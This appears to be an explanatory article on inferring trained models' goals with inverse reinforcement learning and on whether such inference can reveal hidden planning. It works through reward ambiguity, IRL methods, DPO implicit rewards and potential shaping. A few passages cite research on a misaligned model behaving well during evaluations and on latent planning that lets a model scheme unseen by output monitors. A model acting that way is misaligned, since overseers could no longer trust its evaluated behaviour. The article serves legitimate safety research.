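# Inferring a trained model's goals from its behaviour, and whether this can reveal hidden planning

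## What it means to infer a trained model's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use an agent's behaviour to work out a reward function, a scoring rule under which that behaviour would make sense. Researchers have used it to study animals and to teach machines from human demonstrations. More recently, some have applied it to AI models that have already finished training. They record what the model does and fit a reward function to the record, hoping to learn what the model is pursuing. They also hope to learn whether the model plans ahead in its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, where no plan appears in writing. There is no settled method for doing either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that attributing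 goals to an agent helps explain and predict what it does, but they find no established way of doing so reliably for AI agents.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards. At each step the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*, which leads to a new state. The agent's policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A policy need not involve anything like deliberation. A lookup table with one entry per state is a policy, and so is a chess program that examines millions of positions before it moves.

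A reward function R(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to taking an action in a state. Training usually aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards from now on and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which makes the quicker route slightly better. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. At γ = 0, the agent is completely myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

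An agent plans when it uses a model of the environment to predict what its actions would lead to, and chooses or improves them on that basis before acting. An agent can earn a high return without planning when it acts, because training may already have given it a good response to each state. Such an agent can score as well as one that looks fifteen steps ahead, even though it computes only its next move.

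### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to acquire skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system optimises. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of trajectories. All three face a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions make the same policy optimal. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that prefers the reward that best separates the observed policy from inferior ones.

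That formulation assumes that the agent behaves optimally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls an assumption about how reward leads to action a behavioural model. Without one, a reward cannot be inferred from behaviour. Most IRL methods assume some form of noisy optimality, meaning that the agent mostly picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

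The observer's purpose determines how much it matters that the inferred reward is the true one. Skalse and Abate point out that in imitation learning, where the aim is to copy a demonstrator's behaviour, a wrong account of the demonstrator's motives does no harm if the copy performs well. If the aim is to understand those motives, a wrong account is a failure. Someone who applies IRL to a trained model nearly always has this second aim, because anyone who can already run the model has little use for a copy of its behaviour.

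### Why apply it to a trained model

The objective a model acquires can differ from the one used to train it, so developers who chose the training objective may still need to infer the model's goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible models. The mesa-objective is the criterion the trained model uses to select its outputs, if it runs its own selection process, and programmers never specify it directly. The behavioural objective is the one the model's behaviour appears to optimise, which the paper formally defines as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover.

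In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A reward of 1 for reaching a door and a reward of 1 for reaching something red produce identical scores throughout training. If the agent then encounters blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to either.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes a trained agent with the same ambiguity. The agent collects apples in a game with monsters and can pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present. An agent does well under those conditions whether it prefers shields always or only while monsters are present. In 200-step episodes, where agents often destroy all the monsters, this agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco,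 Koch et al., 2021) makes the general point that training a model on an objective R does not guarantee that it will pursue R rather than some proxy for R.

The training objective is harder to pin down with language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the language model is the policy, and the environment only appends the token. Given "The color of the sky", the model picks "is" and then "blue". Only the reward is missing, because the text contains no measure of how good the sentence is.

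In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and further training tunes the language model to score highly on that reward model. The language model is called the base policy before this stage and the tuned policy after it. The reward model is a noisy approximation of what people prefer, and the tuned policy may have absorbed a distorted version of it. Outsiders often cannot examine the reward model. Because the reward signals that RLHF-tuned models internalise remain hidden, *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to extract them from models tuned to avoid toxic text.

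### Four agents that make the same moves

Langosco and colleagues used an idea of Hubinger's to train a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The illustration below uses a version of that maze small enough to check by hand, and nobody has run it as an experiment.

A mouse starts in the bottom-left cell of an open 3 by 3 grid and can move up, down, left or right. Throughout training the cheese is in the top-right cell, where the mouse earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The shortest route takes four moves, two up and two right, in any of six orders. For simplicity, suppose that every agent goes up whenever up and right are equally good. The reward arrives on the fourth move, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A route with two wasted moves has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

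Here are four ways to build the mouse.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Does the cheese's position affect the choice? | Does it consider moves beyond the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches for a shortest route to the cheese and takes the first step | Yes | Yes |
| B | Takes any step that reduces its distance to the cheese | Yes | No |
| C | Takes any step towards the top-right corner, whatever is there | No | No |
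| D | Replays "up, up, right, right" from memory | No | No |

In training, all four agents go up, up, right, right. An IRL algorithm that sees only those moves has to return the same reward, or the same set of candidate rewards, for each agent. A reward for reaching the cheese fits the moves perfectly, as do a reward for reaching the corner and a reward for making each of D's memorised moves in turn. More training episodes would not help, because each one repeats the same trajectory, and neither would a better algorithm. To tell the agents apart, an observer has to change the situation, for instance by moving the cheese, or look inside the agents.

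Training had the same ambiguity, because the reward signal did not distinguish the cheese from the corner and so could not favour A over C. Langosco and colleagues compare the goal that the training signal leaves open to the reward that an IRL observer cannot identify.

A real network may not fit any one of the four types. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues trained, and reports that the network heads for the old corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

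### Three questions to keep apart

**Which reward fits the behaviour?** The answer to this question is a description of the behaviour, and some description is always available. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle. One can always write down a reward that the cap maximises, such as 1 if it behaves exactly as it does and 0 otherwise, but we learn nothing from that reward. So the fact that a reward fits is weak evidence that the system has a goal. The answer is also the same for all four mice.

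**Is the system sensitive to that goal?** Would the behaviour change if the cheese moved or lost its value? A and B track the cheese's position, and C tracks a different goal, the corner. D is the clearest case of a habit, a learned response that does not depend on the current value of its outcome. The answer is easy to misread outside a toy grid because an agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may lack the ability rather than the goal, as Arghal and colleagues warn. A mouse that never finds the relocated cheese in a large maze could be indifferent to cheese or bad at navigating mazes.

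**Does it look ahead to reach the goal?** Only A does. On an open grid, B collects the cheese just as reliably, although it never considers a second move. The fitted reward doesn't show whether a mouse looks ahead either. A far-sighted agent with a reward of 1 at the cheese and γ = 0.9 moves up, up, right, right. So does a completely myopic agent with a reward of 1 for every step that brings it nearer the cheese and γ = 0. An observer could use either description for any of the four mice.

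Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure rather than its input-output behaviour. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well. B is a borderline case because comparing a handful of moves by distance is a very short search. Behaviour can still provide clues. A dead end that forces a step away from the cheese would stop B but not A. A mouse with a large enough table of memorised detours would also get through, though, so success makes look-ahead more likely without proving it.

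The questions also interact in a way that worries people who work on AI safety. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goal could behave well during an evaluation because doing so serves that goal. A reward fitted to that behaviour would be misleading because the system was looking ahead.

### Planning and reasoning that stay inside the network

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person can read any plan that appears there. Latent planning leaves no such text. As a working definition, a network plans latently when it internally represents a future action, word or state, and that representation shapes the steps that lead there. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turn this into a stricter, two-part causal test and warn that such planning could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its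 output.

Latent reasoning is broader than planning because it covers any intermediate step that a network computes but does not write down, whether or not the step concerns the future. In one of their tests, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". To continue correctly, a model has to subtract, which is reasoning, and let the upcoming "1" determine the verb "is", which is planning. They found that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

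Since neither process shows up in text, researchers look for them in activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from those numbers, such as where the cheese is. Arghal and colleagues used probes to decode an agent's position, its goal's location and several of its future moves. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, and Hanna and Ameisen cite evidence that probes pick up unused information. If C's network encoded the cheese's position, a probe would find it even though C would still go to the corner.

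Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the cheese is top-right in one run, where A's first move is up, and bottom-right in the other. If copying a few activations from the bottom-right run into the top-right run makes A go right instead, those activations contain information about the cheese's location that A uses to choose its move.

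Deciding which activations to copy is hard because a single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that represents the activations as a small number of active features, each ideally responding to only one concept. Experimenters can then switch a single feature off, or turn it up, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

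## How a reward function is fitted to behaviour

Every inverse reinforcement learning procedure needs a record of behaviour, a set of reward functions to search, and a behavioural model that links reward to action. Researchers designed the earliest procedures for agents that move from state to state, such as robots and drivers. The version for tuned language models compares the base policy with the tuned policy.

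Most procedures search only among weighted sums of features. A feature φᵢ(*s*) is a number describing a state, for instance whether a car has just hit another one. The reward is then

R(*s*) = w₁φ₁(*s*) + w₂φ₂(*s*) + … = w·φ(*s*)

and fitting it means finding the weights w. The observer chooses the features, so a motive that no feature captures cannot show up in the answer.

### Maximum-margin IRL

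The best-known early procedure comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It relies on the discounted total of each feature that a policy π collects on average, which they call the policy's feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[φ(*s*₀) + γφ(*s*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights.

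The observer needs the expert's trajectories, a model or simulator of the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Average the discounted features over the expert's trajectories to get μ_E. Pick any other policy and compute its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
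3. If that margin is below a small threshold ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

The output is a list of policies, with a set of weights for each round. Step 2 is the same calculation used by a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate two groups of points.

The mouse on the 3 by 3 grid always goes up, up, right, right. Suppose the observer uses two features, entering the cheese's cell and entering the centre cell. With γ = 0.9, the mouse's feature expectations are (0.73, 0). Suppose also that the first comparison policy moves back and forth forever between the start and the cell above it, so its feature expectations are (0, 0). The weights that best separate the two policies are (1, 0), which give a reward only for entering the cheese's cell.

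All six shortest routes are optimal for that reward, and four of them cross the centre. Suppose reinforcement learning returns the route right, up, up, right, with feature expectations (0.73, 0.9). The new weights must now score the mouse's behaviour above both policies, and the weights that do so by the widest margin are about 0.78 for the cheese and −0.63 for the centre. The best policy for this new reward avoids the centre and matches the mouse's feature expectations, so the procedure stops.

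The final reward penalises the centre, though none of the four mice dislikes it. They miss the centre only because of an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's earns a return within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. That is enough for copying a driver. But they acknowledge that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", so it is not enough for understanding the driver's goals.

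*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. It uses the model's own hidden activations for a response as features, and a linear layer turns these into a reward. The loss needs only pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the tuned model and one from the base model, which avoids running reinforcement learning on a language model in every round. That would take a lot of compute. If *d* is the tuned response's reward minus the base response's, the loss is −*d* when *d* is positive and −2*d* when it is negative, which doubles the weight on pairs where the base response gets the higher reward.

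Once most pairs are in the right order, multiplying all the weights by ten lowers this loss further, so the size of the reward depends on how long training runs. The reward also depends on the choice of pairs. In a small demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues used non-toxic outputs from the tuned model and toxic outputs from the base model. Sorting the examples by toxicity puts much of what the procedure is meant to infer into the data beforehand.

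### Maximum-entropy IRL

There may be no single reward that makes a sloppy driver's routes optimal. Abbeel and Ng's method can then match the driver only by mixing several policies. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the mixture with one probability distribution over whole paths. When actions have predictable results, it is

P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z(w)

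where f holds the feature totals along the path and Z(w) adds up exp(w·f) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to 1. A path with one extra unit of reward is *e* times as likely, or about 2.7 times. Many distributions match the expert's average feature totals. This one has the highest entropy, meaning that it favours some paths over others only as far as the match requires.

The algorithm takes the environment, the features and the demonstrated paths as inputs, and starts with arbitrary weights on the features. A backward pass from the end states adds up the exponentiated rewards of every way to continue, which gives the probability of each action. A forward pass uses those probabilities to calculate how often the agent would visit each state, which gives a predicted total for each feature. The algorithm raises the weight of any feature whose observed total is higher than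 predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match. The output is one set of weights and one policy that chooses actions at random with known probabilities.

At each step, that policy chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(*a*|*s*) = exp Q(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*′)

The definition of an action's value, Q, matters. Ziebart and colleagues define it by combining every path that begins with the action. Another model, which they attribute to earlier Bayesian work by Ramachandran and Amir, uses only the value of the best continuation.

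Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The path model gives each route a probability of one third, while the best-continuation model gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. If an observer sees drivers use all three equally often, the path model explains this with equal rewards. Under the best-continuation model, the observer would have to conclude that the shared stretch carries a bonus of log 2, about 0.69. The drivers' behaviour is the same in both cases, so the bonus comes entirely from the behavioural model.

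Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on taxi trips around Pittsburgh. The path model's predicted route matched at least 90% of the real one in 53% of held-out trips. The figure was 51% for the best-continuation model and 43% for the assumption that drivers take the fastest route.

Perfectly regular behaviour can make the fitted weights grow without limit. The mouse never enters the centre, but any finite penalty on the centre leaves some chance that it will, so the algorithm would keep increasing the penalty unless the observer also penalised large weights.

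### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward, whereas a single set of weights does not show how many others would fit the behaviour equally well. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward, assigned before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if that reward were the true one. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the posterior.

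Suppose the mouse's reward is either for cheese or for the corner, and each possibility starts with a probability of 0.5. Both rewards predict the same moves in training, so the probabilities stay at 0.5 after any number of training episodes. Then someone moves the cheese to the bottom-right cell, and the mouse goes up. If a noisy mouse would go up half the time under the corner reward and a tenth of the time under the cheese reward, the probability of the corner reward rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

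*The Alignment Auditor* applies this to language models. In it, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) again pair a tuned response *y*⁺ with a base response *y*⁻ and use a weighted sum of features. Their prior is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which *y*⁺ wins with probability

σ(α[R(*y*⁺) − R(*y*⁻)]), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*))

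and α is a fixed constant. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so they approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They feed in the data in rounds, use each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and take a shrinking spread as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking.

Approximating the weights with separate bell curves can make them look more certain than they are. Suppose two features always occur together, like the cheese and the corner. The data can then fix the sum of their weights but not how the sum divides between them. Separate bell curves cannot represent knowing that one weight is large but not which one. In this case the standard fitting method, which Bou and colleagues use, makes both curves narrow, even though the data still don't show whether the weight belongs to the cheese or the corner.

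### Comparing a tuned model with its base

Most of what a tuned language model does, including its grammar and factual knowledge, comes from training before the tuning. Comparing the tuned model with its base policy isolates what the tuning changed.

In RLHF, developers usually also try to keep the tuned policy close to the base policy. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_base(*y*|*x*)] over the responses *y* that the new policy π gives to a prompt *x*. A constant β sets the price of drifting. For each prompt, tuning tries to maximise

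Σ_y π(*y*|*x*) [R(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_base(*y*|*x*))]

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns it into minimising the average of log(π/π_base) − R/β. Now define a new policy that multiplies each base probability by exp(R/β) and rescales:

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_base(*y*|*x*) exp(R(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

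Here Z(*x*) = Σ_y π_base(*y*|*x*) exp(R(*x*, *y*)/β), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π\* into the quantity to minimise turns it into the KL divergence of π from π\*, minus log Z(*x*). The second term doesn't depend on π. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best possible policy, and if tuning reached the optimum, it is the tuned policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

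R(*x*, *y*) = β log[π_tuned(*y*|*x*)/π_base(*y*|*x*)] + β log Z(*x*)

The reward of a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which tuning changed the response's probability, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

For an example, set β = 1 and suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The base policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The log-ratios are log 1.6 = 0.47 for A and log 0.4 = −0.92 for B. The unknown log Z(*x*) is the same for both, so it drops out of the difference:

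R(A) − R(B) = log 1.6 − log 0.4 = log 4 ≈ 1.39

To check, set R(B) = 0 and R(A) = log 4. Then Z = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the formula for π\* gives A a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8, as it should.

The fitted reward gap depends on β, which outsiders rarely know. With β = 0.1, the same probabilities imply a gap of only 0.14. The calculation also assumes that training reached the optimum. If the true gap were 3 and β were 1, a finished run would give A a probability of 0.95. A run that stopped early, at 0.8, would yield a fitted gap of 1.39.

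### Contrastive IRL

Computing Z(*x*) requires summing a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sum by turning the problem into a guessing game. Its method, contrastive IRL, assumes that the observer can sample from both models but cannot see the reward model or the training logs.

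For each prompt, the observer draws one response from the tuned model and K from the base model (K = 4 by default). A reward network reads the prompt with each response and outputs a single number as that response's score. The procedure turns the scores into probabilities and adjusts the network to make the tuned model's response more probable. The trained network can then score any response.

Z disappears because of how the set of candidates arises. If candidate *i* is the tuned one, the chance of drawing this particular set is π_tuned(*yᵢ*|*x*) times the base probabilities of all the others. Replacing π_tuned with the formula for π\* turns this into exp(R(*x*, *yᵢ*)/β)/Z(*x*) times the base probabilities of all the candidates. Only exp(R(*x*, *yᵢ*)/β) depends on which candidate is the tuned one. Everything else, including Z(*x*), cancels when Bayes' rule compares the possibilities:

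P(*i* is the tuned response) = exp(R(*x*, *yᵢ*)/β) / Σⱼ exp(R(*x*, *yⱼ*)/β)

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the response that came from the tuned model. Beigi and colleagues drop β when they solve for the reward, and their proof sets β to 1. For any other value of β, the network's scores estimate R/β instead of R.

In the two-response example, suppose the observer has one A and one B and knows that one came from each model. The formula gives a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 that A came from the tuned model. Multiplying the probabilities directly gives the same answer, because A coming from the tuned model and B from the other (0.8 × 0.5) is four times as likely as the reverse (0.2 × 0.5).

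With a single base response, the formula becomes σ([R(*y*⁺) − R(*y*⁻)]/β), which is the likelihood that Bou and colleagues use, with α = 1/β. It gives the probability of guessing correctly which model wrote which response. Bou and colleagues describe it as the tuned model's preference for one response over the other, but the model never compared the two.

The guessing game gives the observer little information about the size of large score gaps. Once a gap reaches 10, the guess is right more than 99.99% of the time, and raising the gap to 15 hardly changes the loss. The network can therefore rank obvious cases correctly while getting the size of the gap badly wrong. For responses that neither model ever produces, the score is entirely extrapolated.

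### The implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) tunes language models using the same identity in the opposite direction. The developer starts with pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred in each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer the first response depends only on the difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues replace each reward in that difference with its log-ratio, and Z(*x*) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training then adjusts the policy until its log-ratios predict what people chose. DPO needs no separate reward model, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists as its main simplification over RLHF.

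The quantity β log[π_tuned(*y*|*x*)/π_base(*y*|*x*)] is the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the base policy gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function can be written in this form after adding a term that depends only on the prompt. The added term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

Contrastive IRL estimates the same implicit reward from samples. An observer who can read both models' probabilities can calculate this reward exactly for any response, without fitting anything, by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens. Beigi and colleagues still want a separate network because they can break it down into features, which is harder to do with a reward tied to the policy's own probabilities. However, the network only approximates the exact reward.

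For single tokens, the identity has an extra term. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that when the reward applies token by token, the log-ratio for choosing token *a* after text *s* is

β log[π_tuned(*a*|*s*)/π_base(*a*|*s*)] = R(*s*, *a*) + V(*s*′) − V(*s*)

where *s*′ is the text with the token added and V is the value of the text so far, counting future rewards and the cost of drifting from the base policy. Tuning can therefore make a token more likely because the token itself earns reward or because it leads to text that does. It would be easy to read V as a sign that the model looks ahead, but V comes from the observer's equations. A model that had memorised the right probability for every token would have exactly the same V.

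### Why a fitting reward always exists

The tuned policy in the example could also have been produced without a reward. A developer could collect 100 examples of how a person answers the prompt, 80 of them A and 20 of them B, and train the base model to copy them. Standard training maximises the probability of the examples, so it maximises 80 log *p* + 20 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of A. The maximum is at *p* = 0.8, so the tuned policy again gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, and the fitted reward gap is again log 4. Because the base and tuned policies are the same as before, no method that uses only these two policies can determine whether training used a reward.

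The same is true of any two policies that have the same support, meaning that they give non-zero probability to the same responses. Define the reward as R = β log(π_tuned/π_base). Then exp(R/β) = π_tuned/π_base, so Z(*x*) = Σ π_tuned = 1, and π\* is the tuned policy. The tuned policy is therefore a perfect optimiser of this reward, however it was produced. Language models nearly always meet the support condition, because their final step gives every token some probability unless a sampling rule cuts off the unlikely ones.

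Swapping the two models reverses the sign of the reward, and the base model then counts as a perfect optimiser too. The same would be true of two networks with random weights. *From r to Q* similarly concludes, without using a second model, that any language model's output scores are the optimal values for some token-by-token reward, though possibly a very irregular one. The fact that a reward fits a model's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the model has a goal, as with the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example.

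A restricted reward can at least fail to fit the behaviour. If a weighted sum of ten features predicts the log-ratios of thousands of responses, the observer has learned that tuning changed the model's behaviour in a simple, regular way. But imitation can also produce such regularity. A model trained to imitate letters by unusually polite people would yield a simple reward for politeness, even if it had learned only their phrasing.

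## Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Even if a trained model does pursue a reward, its behaviour may not reveal which one. A reward is non-identifiable if other rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, so more data of the same kind will never identify it. Some of this ambiguity comes from the way rewards add up over time, and would remain even if the observer knew exactly how the agent makes decisions. The rest arises because observers seldom know how an agent makes decisions or what it believes about its environment.

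### Rewards that share a best policy

Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious change with the same property. Give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

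Engineers call this potential shaping. They use it to speed up training, for example by rewarding an agent for each step towards its goal.

The best policy survives because nearly all the added terms cancel, as a short proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows. Entering a state adds γ times its potential. Leaving the state subtracts the potential one step later, when discounting has shrunk it by a further factor of γ. Over a path of *n* steps, only the two ends remain:

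G′ = G + γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The starting state does not depend on the policy. The term for the final state is zero if that state has a potential of 0, as the definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the term to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The proof does not depend on where actions lead, so shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment with the same discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can alter the best policy in some environment.

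An observer who sees the agent in only one environment can rule out even fewer rewards. Skalse and colleagues identify which rewards remain possible when the observer knows every optimal action in every state. The observer can pick any value Ψ(*s*) for each state. A reward R then fits if the expected value of R + γΨ(*s*′) equals Ψ(*s*) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(*s*), by any amount, for every other action. An optimal agent's trajectories rule out fewer rewards still, because they leave the reward almost unconstrained in states that the agent never visits.

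### A corridor where one step is enough

An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2. It can step left or right, but stepping left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 2 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best return from cell 0 is 0.9, and from cell 1 it is 1. In cell 2 it is 0, because the episode is over.

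Now use these best returns as the potentials, so that Φ is 0.9, 1 and 0 for the three cells.

| Move | Original reward R | Shaping term 0.9Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 0 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 1 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Left from cell 1 | 0 | 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Left from cell 0 (stays put) | 0 | 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |

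Under R′, a completely myopic agent goes right in both cells, because going left is penalised and going right is not. Under R, the same agent would have no reason to leave cell 0, where both moves earn 0, but a far-sighted agent would go right in both cells. So an observer who sees an agent go right twice cannot tell whether it looks two steps ahead with reward R or one step ahead with reward R′.

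The formula for the return shows why looking one step ahead can be enough. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that, if an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the shaped return depends on the state where it stopped. For an agent that considers a single step, the leftover term is 0.9Φ(*s*₁), which already includes everything a longer search would have found. The potentials have to be calculated at some point, but the agent need not do this when it acts, since in a neural network they could have been calculated in advance during training.

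*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) proves the general result that shaping with the optimal values reduces the planning horizon to one step. It also shows that if the potentials are off by ε, as they might be when estimated from an expert, an agent that looks one step ahead can miss the best return by an amount on the order of γε/(1 − γ). Looking *k* steps ahead limits the loss to the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9, the multiplier on ε falls from 9 at one step to about 0.5 at ten. Better potentials therefore allow shorter planning, so the same good behaviour is compatible with a range of horizons.

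An observer can even choose how far ahead a fitted reward requires planning. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) proposes fitting a reward with IRL and then picking a potential that makes the reward easier to plan for. This is meant to save computation, but it also means that the planning depth a fitted reward requires is weak evidence about the agent's planning depth.

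The ambiguity in the corridor example also arises in language models. In the token-by-token identity from *From r to Q*, the log-ratio of a token equals R(*s*, *a*) + V(*s*′) − V(*s*). This is potential shaping with V as the potential and γ = 1. Suppose an agent takes this log-ratio as its reward, incurs the usual penalty for drifting from the base policy, and ignores all later tokens. It would multiply each base probability by π_tuned/π_base, which reproduces the tuned policy exactly. Every tuned model with the same support as its base can therefore be described perfectly as a completely myopic agent, however much it plans.

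### Stranger rewards, and what mistakes reveal

The corridor also allows rewards that differ from R in more than their horizon. If Ψ is 5, −3 and 0 for the three cells, then by the rule of Skalse and colleagues, going right must earn 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 from cell 0 and −3 from cell 1. If going left earns 0 from cell 0 and −8 from cell 1, it is still worse than going right in both places, so an optimal agent still goes right twice. The agent accepts −3 for the final step only because turning back would be worse.

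If someone added to cell 1 an exit that ended the episode with a reward of 0, this agent would take it, while an agent with the original reward would walk past it to collect its 1. Skalse and Abate find that the same holds for all the standard behavioural models. The ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the fitted reward only in the environment where they fitted it, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one.

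An agent that makes mistakes gives more away. Suppose that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(κQ), where Q is the action's value and κ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Costly mistakes are then rarer than cheap ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the observer knows κ, this behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping. (When an action can have several results, the behaviour also leaves open how the action's average reward is divided among them.)

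With κ = 10, a noisy agent in the original corridor steps left 29% of the time in cell 0 and 13% of the time in cell 1. An observer can calculate from these rates that stepping left lowers the agent's return by 0.09 in cell 0 and 0.19 in cell 1. Under the strange reward with the 7.7 and the −8, each mistake would lower it by 0.5, so the observer can reject that reward. But the error rates are the same under R and R′, and also for a noisy myopic agent with R′, so they leave the agent's horizon as uncertain as before.

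### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, *p*, which maps a reward to a policy. An observer who knows the policy π is looking for a pair (*p*, R) with *p*(R) = π. Every reward R belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward it receives. Without some assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward.

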